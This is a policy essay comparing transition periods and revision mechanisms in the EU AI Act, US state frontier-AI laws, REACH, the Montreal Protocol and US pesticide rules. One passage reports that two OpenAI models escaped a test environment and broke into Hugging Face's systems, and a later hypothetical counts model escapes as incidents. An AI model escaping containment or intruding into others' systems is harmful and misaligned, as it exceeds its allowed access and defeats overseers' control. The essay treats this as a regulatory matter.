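These reasons all concern lateness, but Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act excessive, thinks its main problems are in its design. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo welcomes the new ban on non-consensual intimate images but thinks the delay mostly postponed these problems. The same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education, so one that works in hospitals may be nearly meaningless in schools. Manufacturers must also combine the Act's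 assessments with those under other product laws. The amendment allows one notified body to do both, but few are qualified to. Raposo expects that a provider without a standard in August 2026 may still lack one when the new date arrives, and says uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money.

Raposo is right that extra time will not make the standards less broad. The objection is weaker where a standard is unfinished. CEN and CENELEC published their first standard within three months of the amendment, fourteen months before hiring tools must comply, and they may finish others in time. But the new dates are fixed, so any further delay to the standards will leave providers less time to prepare.

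Some of the other deadlines are also tight. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should plan their monitoring of high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the duties begin for AI used in hiring and credit. Notified bodies already approved under other product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for eighteen months from July 2026. That permission ends about six months before the duties on AI in regulated products begin, so those bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act by then.

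Caroli also questioned whether the framework would still be relevant two years later, given how often officials say that AI moves too fast for regulators. The detailed technical standards are most at risk of becoming outdated, because the people writing them have to choose test methods that suit the AI systems of their time.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The EU applied duties to general-purpose models before harmonised standards existed. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested such standards and was directing providers to the code of practice instead, although following the code does not give a company a presumption of compliance. The Commission published the code less than a month before the duties applied, so the year without enforcement that followed gave providers time to implement it.

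*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. Andreas Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so it gives the companies' view. Providers could use the year to check whether their models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic risk, draft their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or find another way to comply.

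On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. The requests had legal force because, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) noted, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer. The office had also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

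Enforcement therefore started in an orderly way, and companies had met duties, or at least prepared to, without a single harmonised standard. This weakens the claim that duties on AI cannot start until standards exist. But only a few companies develop frontier models. They are mostly large, deal with one central regulator and need no certificate from a notified body. Hiring software comes from many more providers, some of them small, and national authorities supervise most of these providers. A small provider cannot easily negotiate the meaning of "appropriate accuracy" with several governments.

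The year also had a drawback. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI had confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

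Providers of models with systemic risk had been required to report serious incidents to the office since August 2025. Benifei's complaint suggests that officials were still not the first to hear the news while this duty carried no penalties, though it does not establish whether OpenAI was already obliged to report. The Commission gained its powers less than two weeks after OpenAI's statement. If the same thing had happened in September 2025, the Commission would have had to rely on voluntary answers for almost eleven months.

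Extra time does not necessarily give a regulator enough staff. When enforcement began, the AI Office unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, less than a third of the office's staff. AI Founders, a Czech outlet, reported in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks had asked the Commission to raise the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. The outlet expected enforcement to depend mostly on complaints until then. The recitals of the 2026 amendment call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but legislators left the funding to the EU's normal budget process. If the budget does not grow, the office will still be just as short of staff after a longer grace period.

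### Lead times in other AI laws

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly given companies less notice than the EU has. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) covers the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the one in Illinois. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. The table counts notice periods from signature or publication, which makes the EU periods about a month longer than if they were counted from entry into force.

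| Law | Signed or published | First duties apply | Notice | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 | About 5 weeks | Controls on content and training data; security assessment and filing for public services able to influence opinion |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections |
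| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | About 5 months; about 17 for audits | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | July 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | About 13 months; 25 to enforcement | Documentation and a copyright policy; risk assessment for models with systemic risk |
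| US SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not law | After enactment | 18 months for most measures | Government evaluators inside companies; developer liability for models' unintended actions |
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses | July 2024 | December 2027 | About 41 months | Data governance, documentation, human oversight, robustness |

California could give short notice because the largest developers were already doing much of what it required. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. SB 53 made publication compulsory and added reporting duties that a company can meet with its own staff. Three months is a reasonable time to revise a document and set up a reporting procedure, but a company that had never assessed the risks of its models would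 have found the deadline much harder to meet.

New York requires much the same as California from many of the same companies, but gave them about a year to comply. Developers that already complied in California probably did not need that long, although they must report incidents faster in New York. The state may have needed the time more, since it had to create and open a register of large developers before the law took effect.

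Companies in China had more than five weeks' notice. The internet regulator had published a draft in April 2023, and the final measures drew on an existing filing system for algorithms. Companies that were not ready could also delay their products. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, once it had approval. A short deadline is less disruptive when most of the affected products have not launched yet. In Europe, where employers already use hiring software, a similar deadline could have forced them to stop using tools they relied on.

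Illinois offers the best comparison because its legislature gave the same developers about five months to prepare for the first duties and about seventeen months before the audits begin. Few firms have experience auditing frontier developers, and a developer cannot fix that shortage by working harder. The draft SAFE AI Act also depends on people outside the companies, since the government would have to recruit evaluators and agree on how they would work inside AI laboratories.

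Legislators have therefore mostly given short notice for duties that companies could meet themselves, and in California for duties that the largest companies had largely met already. These laws are not evidence that a government could impose the EU's high-risk requirements on thousands of providers in three months, or that every part of those requirements needs forty-one months. A hiring-software provider does not need a notified body to keep records or assign someone to review the program's decisions. A government following the Illinois approach would start those duties first and allow more time for the parts that need detailed standards.

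### What would show that a transition is too long or too short

An extra month of transition is worth giving if the savings for companies and authorities exceed the harm the duty would have prevented in that month. Nobody has measured either amount for the AI Act. The savings probably vary a lot over time. Before a standard appears, another month does little for a provider except postpone its costs. Just after the standard appears, an extra month can spare the provider rushed work, but once the provider has adapted, more time saves very little. This is why the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start when standards were ready.

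Surveys that find most companies unprepared are weak evidence that a transition is too short, because companies that expect another delay have a reason not to prepare. It is much better evidence if companies started early and still could not finish. For AI in regulated products, regulators could record how long manufacturers wait for a notified body and how many safe products leave the market because no notified body is available to assess them. For hiring software, they could ask companies that started early which requirements they could not meet without a standard, and how much work they had to redo when one was published.

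A transition may be too long if companies finish well before the deadline, or if they do almost nothing until the last few months however much time they have. Shavell warns that exemptions can also draw companies into a market early. If many providers sell a first copy of a new hiring tool in the autumn of 2027 and then leave its design unchanged for years, they will have used the transition to escape the rules. Regulators could detect this by comparing monthly launches before and after December 2027. They should also count the applicants whom non-compliant tools wrongly reject during the delay, since a calculation based only on compliance costs will always support more time.

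The AI Office may already have evidence of whether providers of general-purpose models needed the time, in the answers to its August 2026 requests. If the providers' risk assessments and technical documents date from around August 2025, the companies were ready when the duties began and did not need a year without penalties. If most date from June and July 2026, companies treated the start of enforcement as their real deadline. If companies had worked on these documents since 2025 and still could not complete them, either the transition was too short or the duties were so unclear that more time would not have helped.

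## The argument for laws designed to be updated

Critics and defenders of long transition periods argue about dates, but a third group of scholars thinks the dates matter less than whether anyone can change a rule while companies prepare for it. If a regulator can revise a rule in the thirtieth month of a forty-month transition, the rule may fit the technology when companies have to obey it. Even a short transition helps only briefly if nobody can revise the rule.

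Suppose a regulator revises a rule every R months, and each revision takes L months from the collection of evidence to the day companies must comply. The evidence behind the current version is oldest just before the next one takes effect, when it is R + L months old. If the regulator revises the rule every year and each revision takes six months, the evidence is never more than 18 months old, however long the original transition was. AI task horizons grow about 6-fold to 23-fold in 18 months at the doubling times of four to seven months that METR's data suggest, so even a rule revised yearly falls well behind. The AI Act's requirements for hiring software will be further out of date, and will keep ageing after they apply in December 2027, when they will already be four years old.

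### Rules that come with a plan for revising them

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call this approach planned adaptation. A programme qualifies if the government commits in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. They examined 32 US federal initiatives for revising existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or had changed anything substantial. Some of the others only changed rules or only gathered evidence. For example, the highway safety agency published studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. Only five programmes qualified, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition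 standards for people and for animals.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. For airborne particles, Congress also funded extra research, which became a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. The original limit covered all suspended particles, because regulators were worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the EPA changed which particles it measured as well as the numerical limit. It replaced the original limit with one for particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added one for particles under 2.5.

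*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says regulators should be able to do the same for AI. The report, which California Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, calls for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", and for ways to replace the metric itself. It recommends using training compute only as a cheap first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, partly because more efficient algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can produce.

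Caputo accepts that rules need some detail to mean anything, but warns that "overspecification can prove a trap" as technology and the economy change. A regulator who can revise the details is less likely to be caught in it.

### A reporting duty, step by step

Suppose a legislature passes a law in January 2027 that requires AI developers to report serious incidents starting in January 2028. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A serious incident is one in which a model helps cause a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million of damage.

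The legislature first states the assumptions behind the rule. One is that nearly all serious incidents will involve models above the threshold. Another is that dangerous behaviour will show up as injury or damage. The regulator then knows which findings would prove the rule wrong.

The regulator then starts collecting data on both assumptions during the transition. It cannot test the threshold with mandatory reports alone, because developers of smaller models do not have to file them, so it also needs voluntary reports from users about any model. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining the two. They would start with a narrow definition of an incident, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and widen it if the reports reveal new kinds of harm.

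The law schedules the first review for September 2027 and another every year after. Suppose that by then the regulator has confirmed 50 serious incidents, 20 of which involved models below the threshold. It has also learned of 15 cases in which a model escaped from a test environment without causing measurable damage. Both assumptions would then have failed. Without a review, the duty would start in January with a threshold that misses 40% of the incidents the legislature wanted to hear about.

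Finally, someone needs the power to act on the result. The law could let the regulator lower the threshold, replace it with a score on a test of hacking ability, or add escapes to the list of incidents. It could also require a decision by November, with published reasons if nothing changes. Developers who are already setting up a reporting system could probably adjust it by January. Developers covered for the first time by the new threshold might need a few more months.

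The Center for Data Innovation points out that California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions, whereas the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself.

### Who must act for the rule to change

Updating designs differ mainly in who has to do something before the rule changes, and in what happens if nobody does.

| Design | What changes the rule | If nobody acts | The reporting duty under this design |
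|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | An agency's decision | The old rule continues | The regulator lowers the threshold or replaces it |
| Sunset clause | A vote in the legislature | The rule ends | The duty expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, with or without changes |
| Automatic trigger | A fact that the law names in advance | The rule changes anyway | The threshold is always one-tenth of the compute in the largest disclosed training run |

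Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, compare changes that an agency has to make with changes that happen automatically. Automatic changes are faster but narrower. For example, the carbon market run by a group of north-eastern US states automatically offers extra permits for sale when the price passes a set level, but the mechanism can only add permits. A threshold tied to the largest training run would have the same weakness. It would keep up with bigger training runs, but it wouldn't adjust if developers made their models more dangerous without using more training compute.

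Bennear and Wiener favour automatic changes where regulators have enough data to set the thresholds in advance. Regulators often lack that data for frontier AI, since even specialist evaluators struggled to measure the best models in 2026. A law can also combine the two designs, for instance by requiring the regulator to start a review when a model's measured capability reaches a set level.

An agency with delegated power can respond to what nobody foresaw, but its power lasts only as long as the law or order that grants it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained compute thresholds meant to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

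A sunset clause brings the rule back to the legislature, which can redesign all of it. But if the legislature deadlocks, the reporting duty ends even if most members want to keep some version of it.

### Unpredictable rules and repeated lobbying

Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan. McCray and colleagues take this seriously and ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the government may soon soften or remove. A company that expects a revision in November also has a reason to put off compliance work until then, much as it would if it expected a delay.

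The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, replies in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that legislators can make revisions predictable. They can set the dates and procedure for reviews and limit what the regulator may change. For example, a developer can plan around a threshold that may change once a year by at most a factor of ten.

How often a rule is reviewed can also depend on how expensive it would be to change. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), a recommendation from the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests more frequent reviews where technology changes quickly and less frequent ones where people have made investments that rely on the rule. By this standard, a regulator could revise what an incident report must contain every year, but should be slower to change data requirements that force providers to retrain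 their models.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue instead for laws that need fewer changes. They want legislators to define things by function and specify results instead of methods, because a law that constantly needs amending is unpredictable and may hold back innovation. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input, though the authors say the views are their own.

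Their examples from telecoms show that this approach can work but has limits. In 2002 the EU defined a communications network by what it does, and the definition has since covered many new technologies. But the same directive's definition of a communications service excluded internet calling services such as Skype, even though they did much the same job as a telephone. Companies complained about the unequal treatment until a new law replaced the definition in 2018. Meyers and colleagues also expect independent regulators to fill in the details and keep them current, so their approach still requires updates, though fewer of them.

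Each review also gives companies another chance to weaken the rule. McCray and colleagues were puzzled that neither industry nor public-interest groups campaigned for regular reviews, although both often think agencies get rules wrong. They speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, while public-interest groups fear losing to better-funded opponents if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly. This guess is plausible for AI, where a few developers have far more money and technical information than the groups that criticise them.

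All five programmes that qualified as planned adaptation have some protection against this, because different people assess the evidence and change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while a different agency certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting its advice. The responsible authorities have since carried out more than 80% of its recommendations. This separation protects the evidence better than the final decision, which companies can still lobby over.

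A law without scheduled reviews can also be reopened. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act reopened much more than the Act's dates, and a scheduled review of one threshold would have given lobbyists less of the law to try to change.

### Limits on what legislatures can delegate

Where legislators put a definition affects who can update it. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that the US Congress can amend a statute, while an agency can amend its own regulations. Legislators who want a definition that can change quickly can therefore leave the details to regulations, but only as far as the courts allow.

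Until 2024, under the Chevron doctrine, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright, but it recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) overstates the ruling when it concludes that legislators must now get definitions right themselves because they can no longer pass the job to agencies. Because an agency can no longer count on vague wording to give it the power to define terms, a law that is meant to be updated should say who may change which parts, and on what grounds.

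EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential elements of a law by delegated act. It can raise a compute threshold this way, but the ban added in 2026 needed a vote in the Parliament and the Council. Updating powers are therefore better suited to numbers and technical criteria than to decisions about what a law should forbid.

Tight limits on a regulator's power to update rules reassure people who worry about overreach, but they also make that power less useful. A regulator that may only adjust a FLOP threshold cannot switch to a different measure, the way the EPA did for particles.

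### Powers that agencies do not use

The most damaging objection is that agencies may have the power to update a rule and still not use it. Bennear and Wiener write in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (2021) that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress has been slow. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), they report that at least 40 federal statutes require periodic reviews, which agencies carry out inconsistently. Some agencies fall short because they lack staff or expertise, and some because they do not like to criticise their own past work. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules.

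AI regulators may be no different. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had not committed to updating the AI Act's compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

Better drafting can help. From their interviews, Bennear and Wiener concluded that agencies are more likely to carry out a review when a statute specifically requires it and sets the interval as "every five years" rather than "periodically". A US car safety law is less specific about a duty much like the hypothetical one on AI incidents. It requires the Department of Transportation to set up procedures for updating its rule on early-warning reports from manufacturers, but does not specify how often to use them. Outsiders can also enforce a clear deadline in court. The EPA has repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines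 and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders.

Even the EPA's programme is weak evidence that planned adaptation can work at the speed of AI. The agency set its limit on 10-micrometre particles in 1987 and took ten years to add one for 2.5-micrometre particles. That pace may be acceptable for air pollution, because the particles change little while scientists study them. An AI regulator would have to gather evidence, decide and give companies notice within about a year, while the models it was studying went out of date.

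The case for updatable laws therefore depends on a claim that can be tested against existing laws. If the claim is right, how well a rule fits current conditions when it takes effect should depend less on the length of the transition than on whether someone had the evidence, the power and a deadline to revise it. Rules with all three should have been revised in time for the change to matter. If agencies with all three still left outdated rules in place for years, writing rules that need less updating would work better than relying on the power to update them.

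## What staged chemicals rules achieved

Governments have phased in duties on chemicals since the 1980s and counted the results, so there is a long record against which to test this claim. The largest scheme is REACH, the EU's law on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It gave companies up to eleven years to supply safety data on substances already on the market, and its last deadline passed in 2018.

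### Why older chemicals had escaped testing

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test any substance introduced after September 1981 before selling more than 10 kilograms of it. Substances already on sale by then were exempt, and companies had declared 100,106 of them. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) reported that companies had introduced only about 2,700 new substances since then. The older ones still made up more than 99% of the volume on the market.

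Authorities could demand tests on an older substance only after proving that it might pose a serious risk, which was almost impossible without test results. They also had to assess the risks themselves, and had selected only about 140 substances for full assessment. A company that developed a safer substitute had to pay for tests that the maker of the older product avoided, and the Commission concluded that this had held back innovation. When one enforcement project looked at 1,400 substances at 178 companies, the companies could not say whether about 30% of the substances were legally old or new, which determined the rules that applied.

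The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems has the same structure. Old hiring software will probably lose customers faster than old chemicals did, but an inspector in 2030 will still have to determine when a provider first sold a given design. That may be hard if providers keep no better records than chemical companies did.

### Deadlines set by quantity and hazard

REACH requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. Unregistered substances cannot be sold. New substances came under this rule in 2008, but Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (European Parliament and Council, 2006) gave older ones three later deadlines. Companies had to register the largest quantities first, along with smaller quantities of some especially hazardous substances.

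| Older substances, by yearly amount per company | Deadline proposed in 2001 | Deadline in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | End of 2005 | End of November 2010 |
| 100 tonnes or more, if very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects | No fixed date | End of November 2010 |
| 1 tonne or more, if known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm | No fixed date | End of November 2010 |
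| Other substances, 100 tonnes or more | End of 2008 | End of May 2013 |
| Other substances, 1 tonne or more | End of 2012 | End of May 2018 |

The final deadline slipped by more than five years between the proposal and the law, but the dates did not change after that, so companies could plan around them. Providers of hiring software could not do the same under the AI Act.

Tonnage, like training compute, is easy for a company to measure but only loosely related to harm. The legislators corrected for this by letting certain hazards override tonnage, much as the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the AI Act's compute threshold.

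*Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018) reports 88,319 registrations covering 21,551 substances after the last deadline. ECHA had forecast about 90,000 registrations and 30,000 substances, according to the trade news service ICIS. Christel Musset, ECHA's director of registration, said that the forecasts were some fifteen years old and that companies had dropped products that were not worth registering. Neither explanation shows whether the missing chemicals were harmful or merely sold too little to justify the cost.

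Almost every company that tried to register on time did so. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) records 33,363 dossiers from 5,435 companies for the final deadline. ECHA accepted 562 applications for extra time from companies whose test data would not be ready, a number equal to less than 2% of the dossiers. Eleven years was therefore long enough to file a dossier, though many of the dossiers had serious gaps.

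### What the dossiers contained

ECHA gives a dossier a registration number after checking that it is complete. Judging whether the data are adequate takes much longer, and ECHA is required to do it for only 5% of new registrations.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) reviewed a much larger share for the German Environment Agency (UBA). In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) examined 1,814 dossiers that companies had filed by March 2014 for older substances in the highest tonnage group. They checked whether each dossier met the legal requirements on eight topics, including genetic damage, harm to unborn offspring and toxicity in the environment.

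The researchers first looked for the standard test that REACH prescribes for each topic. Many companies had instead given a reason for skipping the test or used results from a similar substance, which REACH allows under certain conditions. In the second step, the researchers checked whether these arguments met the conditions. If a company relied on a similar substance, for example, they checked that it had explained the similarity and supplied a suitable study, but not that the explanation was scientifically correct. The third step dealt mainly with companies that had combined several weaker pieces of evidence. The researchers required at least two properly documented pieces that together supported a clear conclusion.

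BfR (2018) reported that, on average across the eight topics, 31% of dossiers met the requirements, 32% did not, and about 37% remained undecided. Results varied widely by topic, with 61% of dossiers failing on environmental toxicity and 50% on harm to unborn offspring. These percentages all refer to the same 1,814 dossiers, so at least 61% failed on one or more topics, and the 32% average understates how many were deficient.

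The study is better evidence of what authorities could learn from the dossiers than of how many chemicals are unsafe. A gap in a dossier doesn't mean the substance is dangerous. Some companies may have had a good reason for skipping a test but explained it badly, and others could fill the gap with existing data. But a dossier could also pass with an argument that a specialist would reject.

Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, used similar methods on substances in the 100 to 1,000 tonne group, most of which had the 2013 deadline. In a random sample of 500 dossiers, an average of 45% met the requirements and 24% did not. These companies had more time, but they also had to provide fewer tests, so the better result is weak evidence that a longer transition improves quality.

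*REACH data compliance needs to improve* (2019) reports that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked 286 registrations in 2018 and asked for more information in 211 of them, or 74%. ECHA had mostly picked substances of potential concern, so this figure does not represent registrations in general. Most companies supplied the missing data when asked. In its first decade or so of checks, ECHA concluded 1,442 evaluations, of which 1,235 ended with compliant information. The bottleneck was the number of checks ECHA could carry out. The final registration deadline alone obliged it to open about 1,670 checks, nearly six years' work at the 2018 rate.

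Dossiers also went out of date. Companies must update them when they learn something new about a substance's properties or uses, but Braunschweiler reported that 67% had never been updated, though many of those were only a few months old. Among dossiers not filed for the 2018 deadline, nearly half had never been updated.

The AI Office could have the same trouble with the documents it requested in August 2026. A provider can meet a deadline with a risk assessment that contains very little, and the office will find out only by reading it closely. But the office supervises only a few frontier developers, whereas ECHA received registrations from 13,000 companies.

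### Nanomaterials, a product that changed during the phase-in

Nanomaterials are the closest parallel in REACH to frontier AI. Companies can make these extremely small particles from chemicals that have been on the market for decades, and the particles may be toxic in ways that the ordinary material is not. REACH registers substances mainly by their chemical identity, so a company could cover both forms with one dossier and say little about the nanoparticles.

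The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) explain that several of the standard tests also suited nanomaterials badly. One test for genetic damage exposes bacteria to the substance, but nanoparticles may be unable to get through the bacterial cell wall, in which case a negative result means little. Companies usually estimate whether a chemical builds up in living things by measuring how it divides between water and an oily liquid called octanol, but this often doesn't work for nanoparticles. For the smallest quantities, REACH also required tests of short-term toxicity by mouth, although people are more likely to breathe nanoparticles in.

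The Commission concluded in 2012, before the second registration deadline, that REACH needed more specific requirements for nanomaterials. Member states voted for the new requirements in April 2018, a month before the third and final deadline. At the time, ECHA (2018) acknowledged a gap in knowledge about which registered substances companies were selling as nanomaterials, and in what quantities. The Commission adopted the amendment on 3 December 2018, and it applied from 1 January 2020.

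All the companies with older substances had therefore registered before the new requirements existed. For the 2018 deadline, companies submitted 137 registrations for silicon dioxide and 130 for titanium dioxide, among the most for any substance. Manufacturers also sell both substances as nanoparticles, and a company that did so had to return to a dossier it had finished less than two years earlier.

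The transition period for the amendment lasted only thirteen months, but the Commission and the member states had spent the previous six years deciding what to require. Shorter deadlines for REACH as a whole would not have helped, because even the last one passed before the amendment. If the Commission had acted by 2014, companies with a 2018 deadline could have tested their nanoparticles properly the first time.

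The nanomaterials case fits the claim that a rule stays current when someone has the evidence, the power and a deadline to revise it. The Commission had evidence from its 2012 review and the power to amend the REACH annexes, which contain the data requirements, without reopening the law. But the recitals of the amendment mention no date by which the Commission had to act. One case cannot prove that a deadline would have made it act sooner, particularly since scientists were still working out how to test nanomaterials.

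Like a nanoparticle of a familiar chemical, a general-purpose AI model may look unchanged in the documents regulators hold, even after developers let it reason for longer or connect it to new tools.

### Slow restrictions and an abandoned revision

Registration was only the first stage of REACH. Authorities then have to use the data to decide which substances to restrict, and this has gone slowly. In July 2026 the Commission updated its list of planned restrictions. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) reports that the EU had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages. That is fewer than three a year for a system with more than 21,000 substances, although a single restriction can cover a large family of chemicals and most registered substances may not need one.

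The Commission announced a broader revision of REACH in October 2020. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, lists the problems the revision was meant to fix, including deficient dossiers and imports that break the rules. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors from 29 countries made 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked a required registration.

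The Commission postponed its proposal to revise REACH several times. It produced a draft in September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the draft. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, because companies needed legal certainty. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), this appears to rule out a registration duty for polymers, the group of chemicals that includes plastics.

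The Commission can still amend the annexes, as it did for nanomaterials. The Council's note suggests using this power to request data on types of hazard that the EU has since added to its chemical labelling rules. The existing data requirements have become outdated while remaining fully in force.

The need for certainty, which is the main argument for giving companies long transition periods, also helped to stop the REACH revision. Changing the main requirements of the AI Act would take the same legislative procedure. The 2026 amendment passed quickly, but it mostly gave companies more time. An amendment that required more of them could easily take as long as the REACH revision and might fail in the same way.

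### How the Montreal Protocol brought its dates forward

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original timetable, in UNEP's *Article 2*, required countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries could comply later.

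The treaty also lets governments change these numbers and dates through a procedure called adjustment. They first assess the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. Any proposed change must circulate at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. If governments can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that the countries in that majority account for at least half of total consumption. The decision binds every country in the treaty, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

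The drafters also made the stricter rule the default. The cut to 50% would go ahead unless two-thirds of the governments, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to change it.

Governments first used the procedure in London on 29 June 1990, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). These replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 and took effect in March 1991. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the phase-out forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties, and they took effect in September 1993. Within about five years of agreeing to halve their use of CFCs, industrialised countries had thus agreed to end it by a date two and a half years earlier than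 the original deadline for halving it.

Later adjustments were about as quick. Changes that governments agreed in Vienna in December 1995 took effect eight months later, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Governments were still using the procedure in November 2018, when they agreed changes that would take effect in June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

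Adding a new chemical to the treaty takes longer than making an adjustment because it requires a formal amendment. In 1997 governments adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. According to the United Nations notice, the adjustments would take effect after six months, while the amendment needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before January 1999. The EU similarly distinguishes between delegated acts and full legislation.

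Better law was only part of the reason for this result. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, without which an earlier phase-out would have been much harder to accept. Governments also had regular assessments to base their decisions on. But the procedure let them act on good news about substitutes within months, and the prospect of losing a vote did not keep them out of the treaty, which every country has ratified (UNEP, 2018).

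An equivalent procedure for AI would have to be faster. An adjustment normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, including six months before the vote and six months after the notice. In that time, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows several-fold.

### Pesticide limits reviewed in thirds

In 1996 the US Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which set a stricter safety standard for pesticide residues on food and told the EPA to apply it to every residue limit already in force. There were 9,721 of these limits, according to the EPA's *Tolerance Reassessment*. The agency had to reassess 33% of them within three years, 66% within six and all of them within ten, giving priority to the pesticides that posed the greatest risk.

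The EPA met the first two deadlines and had reassessed 9,637 of the limits, just over 99%, by the third in August 2006. The last 84 took until September 2007. The EPA's *Accomplishments under the Food Quality Protection Act (FQPA)* (2006) reports that the agency confirmed 5,237 limits as safe and recommended revoking 3,200 and modifying 1,200, which together were about 46% of those it had reassessed by then.

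That total somewhat overstates the programme's effect, since some revocations only removed limits for uses that had already ended. But the EPA also cancelled nearly 4,400 pesticide products as part of a related review, and some companies withdrew uses voluntarily rather than pay for new safety data.

The schedule probably worked better than REACH's because it made the regulator decide on every limit. REACH made companies submit data on every substance but required ECHA to examine only a small share of the dossiers. A company could therefore meet its deadline without anyone confirming that its data were adequate.

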